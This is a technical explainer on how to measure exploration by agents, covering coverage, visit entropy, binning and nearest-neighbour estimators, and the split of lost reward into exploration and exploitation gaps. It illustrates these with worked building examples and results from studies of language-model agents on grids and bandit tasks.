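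The last row of the table follows *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026), which calls this number the revisit index and computes it for simulated robots in a disaster area. The paper also reports a dead-zone ratio, the share of cells that no robot visited. For its basic learning agent, coverage was 63.4% and the dead-zone ratio was 36.6%. The two always add up to 100%, so the dead-zone ratio adds no information beyond coverage.

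Real agents also show the gap between coverage and entropy. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exploration method that picks goals that are rarely visited and within reach, and compares it with random actions and two earlier goal-picking methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER. Every method reached full coverage in all three of the paper's grid environments, but their entropies differed considerably because some methods kept returning to the same few areas.

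Low entropy isn't always a fault, though. In the Pendulum task, where an agent has to build momentum to swing a pendulum up, the new method's entropy fell during training. Yang and colleagues explain that the agent can reach the rare positions only by swinging through the common ones many times. Requiring even visits in this task would penalise the agent for a pattern that the physics makes unavoidable.

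### Coverage within a step budget

Neither coverage nor entropy depends on the order of the log. If explorer A had wasted its 64 steps first and then walked round the building twice, both scores would be the same, but after 40 steps it would have seen one room instead of eight. An evaluator can show the difference by reporting *C*ₖ, the coverage after *k* steps, for several values of *k*. Averaging over the whole run of *T* steps gives the normalised area under the coverage curve:

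$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} C_k$$

Explorer A scores 0.96 if it explores first and 0.26 if it explores last. B scores 0.49, so it beats A when A explores last, even though B misses half of the rooms. The area is a good summary if early discoveries are worth more, for example because the agent has to use them in the same run. If only the final map matters, the evaluator should report the final coverage.

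Yang and colleagues computed this area for both measures, with 20 runs per method in each environment. On coverage, their method scored 0.86 and random actions scored 0.40. On normalised entropy, the scores were 0.89 and 0.71. This advantage looks much smaller partly because entropy uses a logarithm. An agent that divides its time equally among only a tenth of 2,500 places has a normalised entropy of 0.71. The comparison between two older methods also depended on the measure. A run of AdaGoal had a 51% chance of beating a run of DISCOVER on coverage, which is no real difference, but a 60% chance on entropy, with an uncertainty interval from 55% to 65%.

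A coverage figure also needs a baseline. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine language models on exploring grids of 19 × 21 cells drawn in text characters. Each step revealed the 5 × 5 cells around the agent. The models had 400 steps, about one per cell, and had to choose every move without writing code or using tools. The table gives the average percentage of cells revealed by five of the models when their instructions contained no worked examples.

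| Layout | Random moves | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 53.7 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 44.0 | 34.9 |
| Medium | 45.8 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| Hard | 35.6 | 89.2 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 43.0 | 16.0 |

A score of 44% on the easy layout is poor compared with the first column. Six of the nine models did worse than random moves on the easy and medium layouts, and five did worse on the hard one. Sandfuchs and colleagues attribute this to a preference for moving up and right. Models with this habit got stuck in corners, which an agent moving at random eventually leaves, and repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred.

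The step budget also affects comparisons among the highest-scoring models. On the easy layout, three models revealed practically everything within 400 steps, so their final coverage doesn't show which explored most efficiently. Coverage after 100 steps might have separated them. On the hard layout, the models' coverage still differed clearly after 400 steps. With five worked examples added to the instructions, GPT-5's coverage on that layout rose to 100% and GPT-5-mini's to 83.2%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 45.2%.

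The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sandfuchs and colleagues consider it plausible that the three OpenAI models were trained on related tasks. The models also had an unusual amount of help. They received their true position and the map revealed so far, with a question mark for every unknown cell. A model could therefore work out its coverage by counting question marks, and only the contents of unseen cells were hidden from it.

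If an agent can choose when to stop, its final coverage depends on that choice as well as on how well it searches. In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) hid pictures of handwritten digits from models and let them look through a small movable window. In the harder version, the picture contains two digits and the window has 13 × 6 possible positions, so the budget is 78 steps. When the models kept their full conversation history, GPT-5.6-Sol used 14 steps on average before naming the digits, and Claude-5-Sonnet used 43. To compare search alone, an evaluator should measure the agents' coverage after the same number of steps, while all of them are still looking.

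### What counts as a place

Every formula so far needs a list of places, which the evaluator has to write. In the building, the evaluator could list the eight room numbers or the seven different pictures. An agent that skips room 6 scores 88% on the list of rooms and 100% on the list of pictures. The evaluator could also record which prizes the agent has taken. The agent can have taken none, any one of the three, or any two, so there are seven possibilities for each room and 56 states in total. Explorer A took nothing, so its coverage falls from 100% to 14%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

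None of these lists is correct in general. The choice should depend on what the agent has to find out. For a robot that has to fit a peg into a hole, *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* counts only the rotation of the arm around the vertical axis, because the robot mainly has to find the correct angle. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports coverage of both observations and positions for the same agents, which shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice. But it divides observation coverage by the highest value among the compared methods, so the best method gets 100% even if it saw only a small part of the environment.

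A list of places can also favour one of the agents under comparison. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm rearranges objects on a table without any task or reward. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, describes the table as a scene graph, a list of the objects and the relations between them, such as a blue block stacked on a tray. The model then generates an arrangement that isn't in its memory of earlier scenes, checks whether the plan is physically feasible, and sends commands to the arm.

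The evaluator in this study also counts distinct scene graphs and computes the entropy of visits to them, but it builds the graphs differently. In simulation, a program derives them from the objects' true positions, which none of the agents can read. No true positions are stored for the real robot, so the experimenters used a separate image-recognition system. If the evaluator had used the agent's own descriptions, an agent that described one arrangement in two ways would have received credit for two discoveries.

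Lee and colleagues report that their agent's entropy was 4.1 to 7.8 times that of two reinforcement learning methods that reward unfamiliar observations. The ratio is hard to interpret because entropy is a logarithm. If a baseline had an entropy of 1 bit, equivalent to two equally common scenes, then 4.1 bits would correspond to about 17 such scenes and 7.8 bits to more than 200. The agent's entropy was clearly higher, but the measure favors it because it was instructed to seek new scene graphs, while the baselines were rewarded for new images. A robot can produce many new images by pushing one object around without changing any relation in the graph.

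The agent reached 82% to 122% of the scene diversity of human experts, who knew what the evaluation measured. In simulation, the agent and people did about equally well over the first 50 changes to the scene, but the agent did better after that. Lee and colleagues attribute its later lead to people forgetting which scenes they had already made.

### Reached, seen and important

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a visit. In the building, the agent sees only the room it is in, so reaching a room and seeing it are the same. If the doors were made of glass, an agent walking along the upper row would see every room below it and finish with 50% of the rooms reached and 100% seen. Sandfuchs and colleagues count seen cells, and so does *WISE* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays Minecraft. Seeing is enough if the agent only needs a map, but not if something can be discovered only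 on the spot, such as whether a chest is locked.

A coverage percentage depends on the size of the map it refers to. *WISE* reports coverage of a map of 128 × 128 cells after 5,000 and 10,000 steps, but of a map of 384 × 384 cells after 20,000 and 40,000 steps. The larger map has nine times as many cells, so half of the small map would be less than 6% of the large one. A single curve through all four figures could therefore show a drop even though the agent had explored more.

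Total coverage treats an empty corner and the room with the best prize alike. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) points out that complete exploration may be unnecessary, and in very large environments impossible. An evaluator can respond by giving each place a weight *w*:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{s\ \text{visited}} w(s)}{\sum_s w(s)}$$

If the weights are the values of the prizes, explorer B has covered 8 of 18 points, or 44%. *Behavioral Exploration* instead counts only states that a demonstrator visits with at least a certain probability. Both approaches require a judgement about what matters, and the second leaves out any important states that the demonstrator seldom or never visits.

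Toh and colleagues could avoid much of this difficulty because they knew which parts of the picture mattered. For pictures with two digits, they measured how much of each digit the agent had uncovered and kept the lower of the two values. An agent that uncovers all of one digit and none of the other scores 0, even if it has uncovered a fair share of the whole picture. The models named only one digit in 323 episodes, and in 238 of those they had uncovered no pixels of the other.

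An agent can score better on the revisit index without searching more completely. When Gemini-3.7-Flash kept its memory as free text, 45.1% of its moves led back to places it had already seen. When it kept a map with coordinates, 13.6% did, but it still missed one digit completely in 23 of 100 episodes, compared with 24 when it used free text.

### One episode or the whole training run

Suppose an agent in the building walks through rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one episode and rooms 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the next. Its average coverage per episode is 56%, but its lifetime coverage, counted over both episodes, is 100%. Lifetime coverage measures how much of the building has ever appeared in the agent's training data, while coverage per episode measures how well the agent explores when it has to start again.

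The best-known room counts in the field are lifetime figures. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, worked on Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. Their intrinsic reward uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The other, *f̂*, learns from the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers, and the agent's reward is the remaining error:

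$$r^{i} = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones accumulate. Because *f* always gives the same output for the same observation, an unpredictable next step doesn't keep the error high.

Some of the agents in this study trained on this reward alone, without the game score, and were not told how many rooms there were. They consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. The best earlier methods that used neither demonstrations nor the game's internal state had found about half, even with the score. The room count was therefore strong evidence at the time that curiosity alone could drive extensive exploration.

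The count of 21 rooms covers an entire training run, so it isn't evidence that an agent could walk through all 21 in a single game. Most experiments in the paper used 128 copies of the game in parallel and nearly two billion frames. Burda and colleagues note that the agents had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it had become familiar, so their scores didn't stay high. The number of rooms visited per game could also have fallen while the total for the training run kept rising.

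Rooms are useful milestones because they are easy to count and hard to reach by accident. Logging them also makes the noise trap easy to spot. A comparison agent, which received the game score plus a reward for errors in predicting the next observation, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. But a room count leaves out what happens inside the rooms. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, so the agent must leave two easier doors closed to open the two final doors and finish the level. An evaluator who cares whether the agent has ever tried saving its keys has to add the number of keys to the definition of the state.

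Pooling visits from several agents raises a similar issue. The orchard study combines the visits from all its scouting routes before computing the entropy, because the routes are supposed to complement one another. The pooled score is right for judging the team, but it doesn't show which route covered new ground.

### Bins and neighbours in continuous spaces

An evaluator can count visited rooms or grid cells directly. A robot arm's position can vary continuously, so the arm almost never returns to exactly the same position, and the evaluator has to group nearby positions before counting. The usual method is to divide each dimension into intervals, which splits the space into bins, and then count the bins visited.

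Coverage depends on the size and shape of the bins. Merging the building's rooms into an upper and a lower row raises explorer B's coverage from 50% to 100%, because B has visited both rows, while merging them into a left and a right half leaves it at 50%. Very small bins can keep every agent's score low. If each room were divided into 100 tiles, even a perfect explorer could visit at most 80 of the 800 tiles in 80 steps, for a score of 10%.

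The number of bins also grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues use 50 bins per dimension, or 2,500 for two dimensions. The full version of their moon-landing task has eight dimensions and would require about 39 trillion bins, nearly all of which would stay empty however well the agent explored. For that task, they estimate the entropy from distances between data points instead.

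Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, tested such measures on artificial data with 25 dimensions. An evaluator computes offline measures from recorded data after training. The researchers generated points whose spread they controlled, so they knew roughly how each score should change.

Their rule for the bin count aims at an average of five points per bin. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, it divides each dimension into

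$$m = \left\lceil \left(\frac{N}{5}\right)^{1/d} \right\rceil$$

intervals. With 1,000 points in two dimensions, that makes 15 intervals and 225 bins. In 25 dimensions, *m* is 2, the smallest number that divides anything, and there are already 2²⁵ bins, or more than 33 million. Practically every point then has a bin to itself. Even a tiny cloud in the exact centre of the space straddles all the dividing lines, so its points land in as many different bins as points spread over the whole space. Hollenstein and colleagues concluded that bin counts aren't useful in high dimensions.

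Two other measures avoid bins but can't detect gaps in the data. The bounding-box mean is the average side length of the smallest box that contains all the data. In the building, an agent that somehow visited only rooms 1 and 8 would get the full score, because those rooms lie at opposite corners. The nuclear norm sums the variance of the data in every dimension, so it gives too much weight to the most distant points. When the experimenters moved two clusters of points further apart, both measures failed to reflect the large unexplored region between the clusters.

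Hollenstein and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the data with perfectly even exploration. It uses the relative entropy *D*(*P*‖*Q*), which averages log(*p*/*q*) over the distribution *P* and is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical. With *U* for the uniform distribution and *Q* for the distribution of the agent's visits, the score is

$$X = -D(U \Vert Q) - D(Q \Vert U)$$

Its maximum is 0. The two explorers show why it has two terms. *D*(*Q*‖*U*) equals log₂ 8 − *H*, so it contains the same information as the entropy of visits. It is 1.84 bits for A and 1 bit for B. *D*(*U*‖*Q*) measures how badly the agent neglected places that uniform exploration would have included. It is 1.69 bits for A but infinite for B, which never entered four of the rooms. The combined measure therefore ranks A first, while entropy alone ranks B first.

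In a continuous space, the evaluator doesn't know *Q* and has to estimate it. One method uses the distance *R*ₖ(*x*) from a point *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the *n* recorded points:

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,R_k(x)^d}$$

*V*_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, or π in two dimensions. Suppose an agent has visited 100 points in a square with sides of length 1, and the fifth-nearest neighbour of one point is 0.1 away. The estimated density there is 5/(100 × π × 0.01), or about 1.6 times what even coverage would give. The Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate, which Yang and colleagues used for the moon-landing task, is also computed from nearest-neighbour distances. The entropy of a continuous variable depends on the units of measurement and can be negative, so the estimate is only useful for comparing agents on the same task and scale.

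Density estimates based on distances between neighbours are too low near the edge of the space. At a corner of the square, only a quarter of the circle around a point lies inside, so the search for five neighbours has to reach twice as far and the estimated density is a quarter of the true one. The error grows with the number of dimensions. An alternative estimator mixes the agent's data with points drawn from the uniform distribution and, instead of measuring distances, checks which set supplies more of the nearest neighbours around each point.

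The choice of estimator changed the results substantially. In one test, the cloud of points grew larger than the permitted space, and the experimenters moved any points outside it to the nearest boundary, much as an agent that overshoots slides along a wall. Exploration should peak when the cloud exactly fills the space and then decline. The estimator based on neighbour ratios came closest to this pattern. In the test with the two separating clusters, however, it reached a built-in limit, and the distance-based version appeared to do better. An evaluator should therefore test an estimator on artificial data similar to the agent's before relying on it.

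Using the uniform distribution as the target assumes that good exploration covers the space evenly. Hollenstein and colleagues chose it as the most general case and recommend a different target if the evaluator has a rough idea of where the goal is. They also suggest measuring coverage in the space that matters for the task. A robot arm with many joints can bring its hand to the same point in many ways, so an agent can cover much of the joint space while the hand stays in one place.

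## Telling poor exploration from poor use of what was found

An agent that ends an episode with little reward may have missed the valuable places, or it may have found them and used them poorly. Neither return nor coverage shows which happened.

Two new agents show the problem. Each gets one ordinary 12-step episode in the building. Agent C moves right into room 2, takes the prize worth 2, continues along the upper row, comes back along the lower row and stops in room 5. It has entered every room and seen every prize, but its return is 2. Agent D walks along the upper row without taking anything, goes down into room 8, takes the prize worth 10 and stays there. It has seen the prizes worth 2 and 10, and its return is 10.

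### Splitting the lost reward in two

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, by Tim Grams and colleagues, separates the two causes with an exploitation oracle, a planner that computes the best return possible using only what the agent has discovered. The oracle receives the agent's record after the episode and has the same limits as the agent, here 12 steps and two prizes. With D's record it can collect 2 + 10 = 12, and with C's it can collect 10 + 6 = 16, which is also the best possible return in the building.

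The evaluator then computes two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{explore}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{oracle}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{exploit}} = R_{\text{oracle}} - R_{\text{agent}}$$

The exploration gap is the reward that even a perfect planner couldn't collect from the agent's record. Since the planner makes no mistakes, the only possible reason is that the record lacks something. The exploitation gap is the reward that was within reach of the agent's discoveries and that the agent didn't collect. When the evaluator adds the two gaps, the oracle's return cancels out:

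$$\Delta_{\text{explore}} + \Delta_{\text{exploit}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{agent}}$$

This total is the agent's regret, which is how far its return fell short of the best possible. The record includes everything the agent did in the episode, so the oracle can do at least as well as the agent, and neither gap can be negative.

| Agent | Coverage | Return | Oracle return | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
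|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100% | 2 | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 63% | 10 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Agent D does better on return, while agent C does better on the exploration gap. C is the better choice for someone who wants an agent to scout a building for others, even though it brought back almost nothing.

The exploration gap also differs from coverage. The agent that took the 6 and then the 10 at the beginning of the report visited rooms 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Its coverage is 63%, the same as D's, but its exploration gap is 0, because the three rooms it missed contain nothing that would have raised its return. If room 4 had held a prize worth 20, the best possible return would have been 30 and the exploration gap 14. Explorer B, which circled through four rooms and never saw the 10, would have an exploration gap of 8.

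### What the planner may use

An evaluator has to define precisely what the agent has discovered, including routes as well as places. C never used the door between rooms 1 and 5, so the oracle has to take the long way to room 5. It collects the 10 in step 5 and the 6 in step 9, which is within the 12 steps. If episodes lasted only 8 steps, a planner with the full floor plan could still collect 16, but the oracle could collect only the 2 and the 10. C would then have an exploration gap of 4 despite having entered every room, because it hadn't discovered the short way to room 5.

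A planner can also make errors when rooms look alike. Suppose an agent walks through rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one episode and rooms 1, 5 and 6 in the next, and rooms 3 and 6 look the same. A planner that joins the two routes by their pictures will treat rooms 3 and 6 as one room, and may plan to reach room 4 by going down, right and right, which actually leads to room 7. The evaluator can avoid this error by joining routes with the true room numbers, but then the planner has information that the agent lacks. Part of the exploitation gap may then come from pictures that the agent couldn't tell apart. Grams and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent observes the state itself.

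They also assume that the planning problem is solvable, and suggest dynamic programming, which builds the best plan for a whole problem from the best plans for its parts. Dynamic programming guarantees the best answer in a small world. But choosing which prizes to collect on a walk of limited length is an orienteering problem, and the work needed to solve one exactly grows very quickly with the number of prizes.

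An approximate planner would count some poor exploitation as poor exploration. If it found a plan worth only 12 in C's record, C's exploration gap would appear to be 4 instead of 0, and its exploitation gap 10 instead of 14. The sum would still be 14, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

Their remaining assumption is that the world is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. One visit is then enough to learn what a place is worth. Suppose instead that the prize in room 2 is a closed box, and the agent learns its value only by taking it. The box is worth 12 one time in six and nothing otherwise, so its average value is still 2 and the best expected return is still 16. An agent opens the box once and happens to get 12, and it has also seen the 10. A planner that assumes the box is always worth 12 computes a return of 12 + 10 = 22. The exploration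 gap is then 16 − 22 = −6, which makes no sense because no plan can average more than 16.

The evaluator could score the planner's choice by its true average, 2 + 10 = 12, for an exploration gap of 4. But this gap has a different meaning, because the agent could have it even after entering all eight rooms if it still needs more experience with the box. Opening the box again would then be exploration, even though the agent has already been in room 2.

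Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied how agents in a simulated laboratory divide a fixed number of measurements between new candidates and repeat tests. Each measurement is noisy, so a high reading can come from a good candidate or from luck. The evaluator knows every candidate's true value. Of five language models, three spent most of their measurements on repeat tests. On artificially generated data, another made the opposite mistake of trusting single readings, and all five models made worse final choices than a basic scripted strategy.

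Karim and Keon traced the excessive re-testing to the models' difficulty in generating new candidates. When they gave the models a list of untried candidates, the models repeated fewer tests, and two of them made much better choices on real protein data. When test results are noisy, a high share of repeated tests can therefore mean either careful measurement or a failure to generate new candidates. The evaluator needs the true values and the size of the noise to tell which.

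### What the gaps revealed in Treasure Rooms

Grams and colleagues tested their method on language models in Treasure Rooms, square grids of 16, 25 or 49 connected rooms. Randomly chosen rooms contain balls, each with a random value between 1 and 10. An episode ends when the agent has collected three balls or gone through the maximum number of doors, which depends on the distance to the furthest room. The agent then starts again from the same room with the same layout, and keeps a history of everything it has done. Its instructions are to gather information that will help it obtain a higher return.

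The table shows results from the last episode for four language models and an agent that moved at random, averaged over the three grid sizes. The gaps are fractions of the best possible return.

| Agent | Coverage | Return | Oracle return | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 69% | 3.13 | 14.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 11.38 | 14.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
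| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 13.08 | 15.03 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| o1-mini | 88% | 11.76 | 19.40 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79% | 13.86 | 19.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o collected more than three times as much reward as the random walk, but the oracle could do equally well with either agent's record. By the end, what GPT-4o had found was no more useful than what the random walk had found, so its advantage came from making better use of what it found. Ranking the agents by coverage alone would have put the random walk clearly ahead.

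The tie holds only for the last episode. Averaged over all episodes, GPT-4o's exploration gap was 0.35, against 0.49 for the random walk, so GPT-4o found its good balls earlier. It came close to its final oracle return after less than half as many interactions as the random walk, then made little further progress. All the language models that Grams and colleagues tested showed this pattern, settling quickly on what they had found while better balls remained undiscovered.

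o1-mini also earns a lower return than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its exploration gap is about a fifth as large. All these models date from 2024, so their results illustrate what the method can reveal rather than how well current models explore.

Grams and colleagues tried replacing the planner with a language model told to stop exploring and collect as much as it could, but the estimates weren't reliable. Any mistake the model makes while exploiting lowers the measured return and looks like missing information.

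The two gaps can also show the effect of changing the instructions. On the largest grid, the experimenters told the models to ignore the task and visit places they hadn't seen. The exploitation gap increased in every model. For Mistral Large 2, the exploration gap stayed about the same, so the new wording mainly changed how much reward the model gave up while exploring. Even this direct instruction wasn't enough for small models, and Mistral 7B still had an exploration gap of 57% at the end.

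Because the balls lie in random places, an agent has to see the whole grid to be sure of finding the best three. Good coverage and a small exploration gap therefore tend to go together in these tests, and Grams and colleagues name this as a limitation. A world with clues pointing towards the valuable rooms would better test whether an agent explores intelligently.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests language models on exploration and exploitation separately, with tasks based on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Every model did worse at exploitation than a simple linear regression, even with the help of tools or summaries. The models were useful for exploration when the options had meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates from a very large set. Testing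 the two skills separately doesn't explain why a particular run that required both went badly.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) divides each model's reward by the maximum possible reward, which measures the total loss but doesn't separate poor exploration from poor use of what was found. The models consistently did worse than simple strategies that explored first and exploited afterwards. To find out why, the researchers had to look through individual episodes of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the task was to find the highest point of an unknown landscape, the model often settled on a lower peak early and used most of its remaining queries nearby. If the readings are exact, the oracle for such a task simply picks the highest point queried so far. A model that reports this point has an exploitation gap of zero, so its entire loss comes from exploration.

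### Why a loss is not a list of mistakes

The exploitation gap uses everything in the agent's record, including what the agent learned too late to use. C took the 2 in its second step, before it had seen any other prize. That left it with one pick, so its return could be at most 2 + 10 = 12. Only an agent that already knew in step 2 that better prizes lay ahead could reach the oracle's 16. So 4 points of C's exploitation gap of 14 come from a choice it made without knowing about the other prizes.

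C missed the other 10 points because it didn't use what it had found. It walked past the 10 in room 8 with a pick left. When it stopped in room 5 after 8 steps, it knew where every prize was and had just enough time to go back and take the 10. It could also have taken the 6 where it stood.

D's smaller gap of 2 also came from a mixture of reasonable and poor decisions. Leaving the 2 behind on the way out was reasonable, because it saved a pick for better prizes that might have been further on. Staying in room 8 with 7 steps left was a mistake, because D could have gone back for the 2 in 4 steps or used the time to look at rooms it hadn't entered. The gap measures how much D lost but doesn't show which decision caused the loss.

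An evaluator can judge an outcome with full knowledge, but should judge a decision only against what the agent could have known at the time. The exploration gap measures an outcome. An agent that skips room 4 has no gap if the room is empty and a large one if it holds a prize worth 20, although the decision to skip the room was the same. This luck averages out over many buildings with the prizes in different places, but not in a single building.

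Grams and colleagues interpret the exploitation gap as the reward an agent gives up to explore. A large gap may be a fault, or the exploration may be worth the lost reward. The evaluator has to look at the individual decisions to find out which.

### Scoring single moves on a hidden map

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that, without access to the agent's reasoning, distinguishes poor exploration from poor use of what was found. The agent moves through a grid and sees only its position, the directions it can move in and whatever is in its current cell. Some cells contain tasks, and some tasks have prerequisites. To make tomato pasta, for example, the agent must first find pasta and tomato sauce. The prerequisites form a hidden task graph. When the agent finds a task, it learns which other tasks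 are directly connected to it, but not where they are.

The agent succeeds if it completes a final goal task before it runs out of steps. If it finds a task before meeting its prerequisites, it has to come back later. In the main experiments, the tasks have random four-character names, so the agent can't guess from the names what it needs next.

The evaluator tracks two sets and uses them at each step to determine which cells count as worthwhile targets. The open cells are those the agent knows it can enter but hasn't entered. The ready tasks are those the agent has found and met the prerequisites for, but hasn't completed.

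| Situation | Targets | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No task is ready | All open cells | Explore |
| 2. The goal is ready | The goal's cell | Exploit |
| 3. Other tasks are ready, and no open cells remain | The cells of the ready tasks | Exploit |
| 4. Other tasks are ready, and open cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Either |

In the fourth row, the method accepts either choice because the agent might have good reasons for both. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent that can walk back to a ready task in 5 steps through familiar cells or in 7 steps through 5 new ones. The longer route may save time later if the new cells contain something useful, and only someone with the full map and task graph could say which route is better.

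A move is a gain if it enters a target cell or shortens the distance to at least one target. Any other move is an error, unless it completes a ready task or enters an open cell. This rule is lenient because the agent can approach any target, and doesn't have to choose the nearest one or follow a particular plan.

### Detecting an agent that walks in circles

The leniency creates a loophole. Suppose four explored cells form a square, with one open cell just beyond each corner and no task ready. If the agent walks round the square, each move brings it closer to the open cell beyond the next corner. Every move therefore counts as a gain, and the agent could circle forever without committing an error.

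Park and colleagues close the loophole with a stale score. It covers all the moves since the agent last made progress, meaning since it last completed a ready task or entered an open cell. Let *V* be the set of cells and *E* the set of connections between cells that the agent has used in that time. If *m* counts how often the agent has used each one, the score is

$$S = c + e + n$$

$$c = |E| - |V| + 1, \qquad e = \sum_{\text{connections}} \max(m-2,\,0), \qquad n = \sum_{\text{cells}} \max(m-2,\,0)$$

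The term *c* counts closed loops, *e* counts every use of a connection after the second, and *n* counts every visit to a cell after the second. Going into a dead end and coming back uses each connection twice, so the method allows two uses without penalty. This limit comes from a result in graph theory that an explorer can search an unknown network completely without using any connection more than twice.

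If there is more than one target, a move that gains is still an error if it raises *S*. The complete rule is

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the move makes progress} \\ 1 & \text{if it makes neither progress nor a gain} \\ 0 & \text{if it gains and there is one target} \\ \mathbb{1}[S_t > S_{t-1}] & \text{if it gains and there are several targets} \end{cases}$$

With a single target, the stale score isn't necessary. An agent that keeps getting closer to one cell must eventually arrive.

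Suppose the agent in the square starts in the northwest cell and walks clockwise. The start counts as a visit.

| Move | Cell entered | *c* | *e* | *n* | *S* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Northeast, southeast, southwest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Northwest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 to 7 | Northeast, southeast, southwest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 8 | Northwest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
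| 9 | Northeast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | Southeast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

The fourth move closes the loop. The next three moves repeat the agent's route, but each cell and connection is still within its limit of two. The eighth move is the third visit to the northwest cell. From the ninth move on, every step uses both a cell and a connection at least a third time, so it is an error. These are all exploration errors because no task is ready.

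The agent could have entered an open cell in a single move from any corner, yet the metric counts only two errors in almost two rounds. Park and colleagues deliberately made the count lenient. They want to flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, and a short detour over familiar ground can be reasonable. The error count is therefore best read as a minimum.

A low error rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because entering an open cell always counts as progress, however poorly the agent chose it. An agent that keeps leaving single cells behind and making long trips back for them may waste many steps without an error, since each trip brings it closer to a target. The waste would show up in the number of steps it needed to finish.

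### From single errors to error rates

An error in the first situation counts as an exploration error, and one in the second or third as an exploitation error. An error in the fourth counts as both, because the agent could have explored or exploited and did neither. To obtain rates, the evaluator divides the exploration errors by the number of steps in the first and fourth situations, and the exploitation errors by the number of steps in the second, third and fourth.

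Suppose a run has 100 steps. In 60 of them no task is ready, and the agent makes 6 errors. In 20, both kinds of target are available, and it makes 4. In the last 20, the goal is ready and it makes none. The exploration error rate is (6 + 4)/80 = 12.5%, and the exploitation error rate is 4/40 = 10%. All four errors in the exploitation rate happened when exploring would have been equally acceptable, so the 10% is not clear evidence that the agent uses known information poorly. Reporting the error rate for each situation as well would make the diagnosis clearer.

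An agent's path determines how many steps fall into each situation, so the rates for two agents on the same map can have very different denominators. Park and colleagues therefore treat the rates as descriptions of behaviour and advise against using them alone to rank agents.

### Thirteen models on the hidden grid

The study tested 13 language models from 2025 and early 2026: six versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, three Gemini models, three Claude models and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The maps varied in size, corridor width and number of tasks (four to eight). The agent's step limit was three times the number of accessible cells.

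Success rates ranged widely, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100%. Across the 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for almost all of the variation in success, with an *R*² of 0.947. The corresponding figure for exploitation error was 0.006, which is practically no relationship. (An *R*² of 1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a straight line.)

The structure of the task explains much of this contrast. An agent can't complete the goal without finding the tasks that lead to it, so poor exploration prevents success. An agent that finds very little seldom has a ready task to handle badly, so it can fail with a low exploitation error. The result doesn't mean that exploitation is unimportant in general. A correlation with success alone also can't show that the score measures exploration.

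The two models with perfect success rates spent similar shares of their steps on pure exploration during the first half of an episode, but behaved differently after that. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to enter new cells on its way to a goal, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight there through familiar cells, even when a route through new cells would have been equally short. The method accepts both styles, and neither hurt performance on these maps.

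Instructions shifted the errors in the expected direction. A sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration reduced its exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099 and raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. A sentence favouring exploitation reduced its exploitation error from 0.143 to 0.129, but its success rate fell to 50%. The error values are comparable only within this experiment. In another part of the study, GPT-4.1 had the same 63% success rate without extra instructions, but its exploration error was 0.297.

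### Deciding what the agent could have known

Judging a decision fairly depends on what counts as knowledge available to the agent, and the most important case is what it has observed but forgotten. Park and colleagues judge each move against everything the agent has observed so far, so they fault an agent for not going to an open cell even if it has forgotten the cell. This does not settle whether the agent explored poorly or kept poor records.

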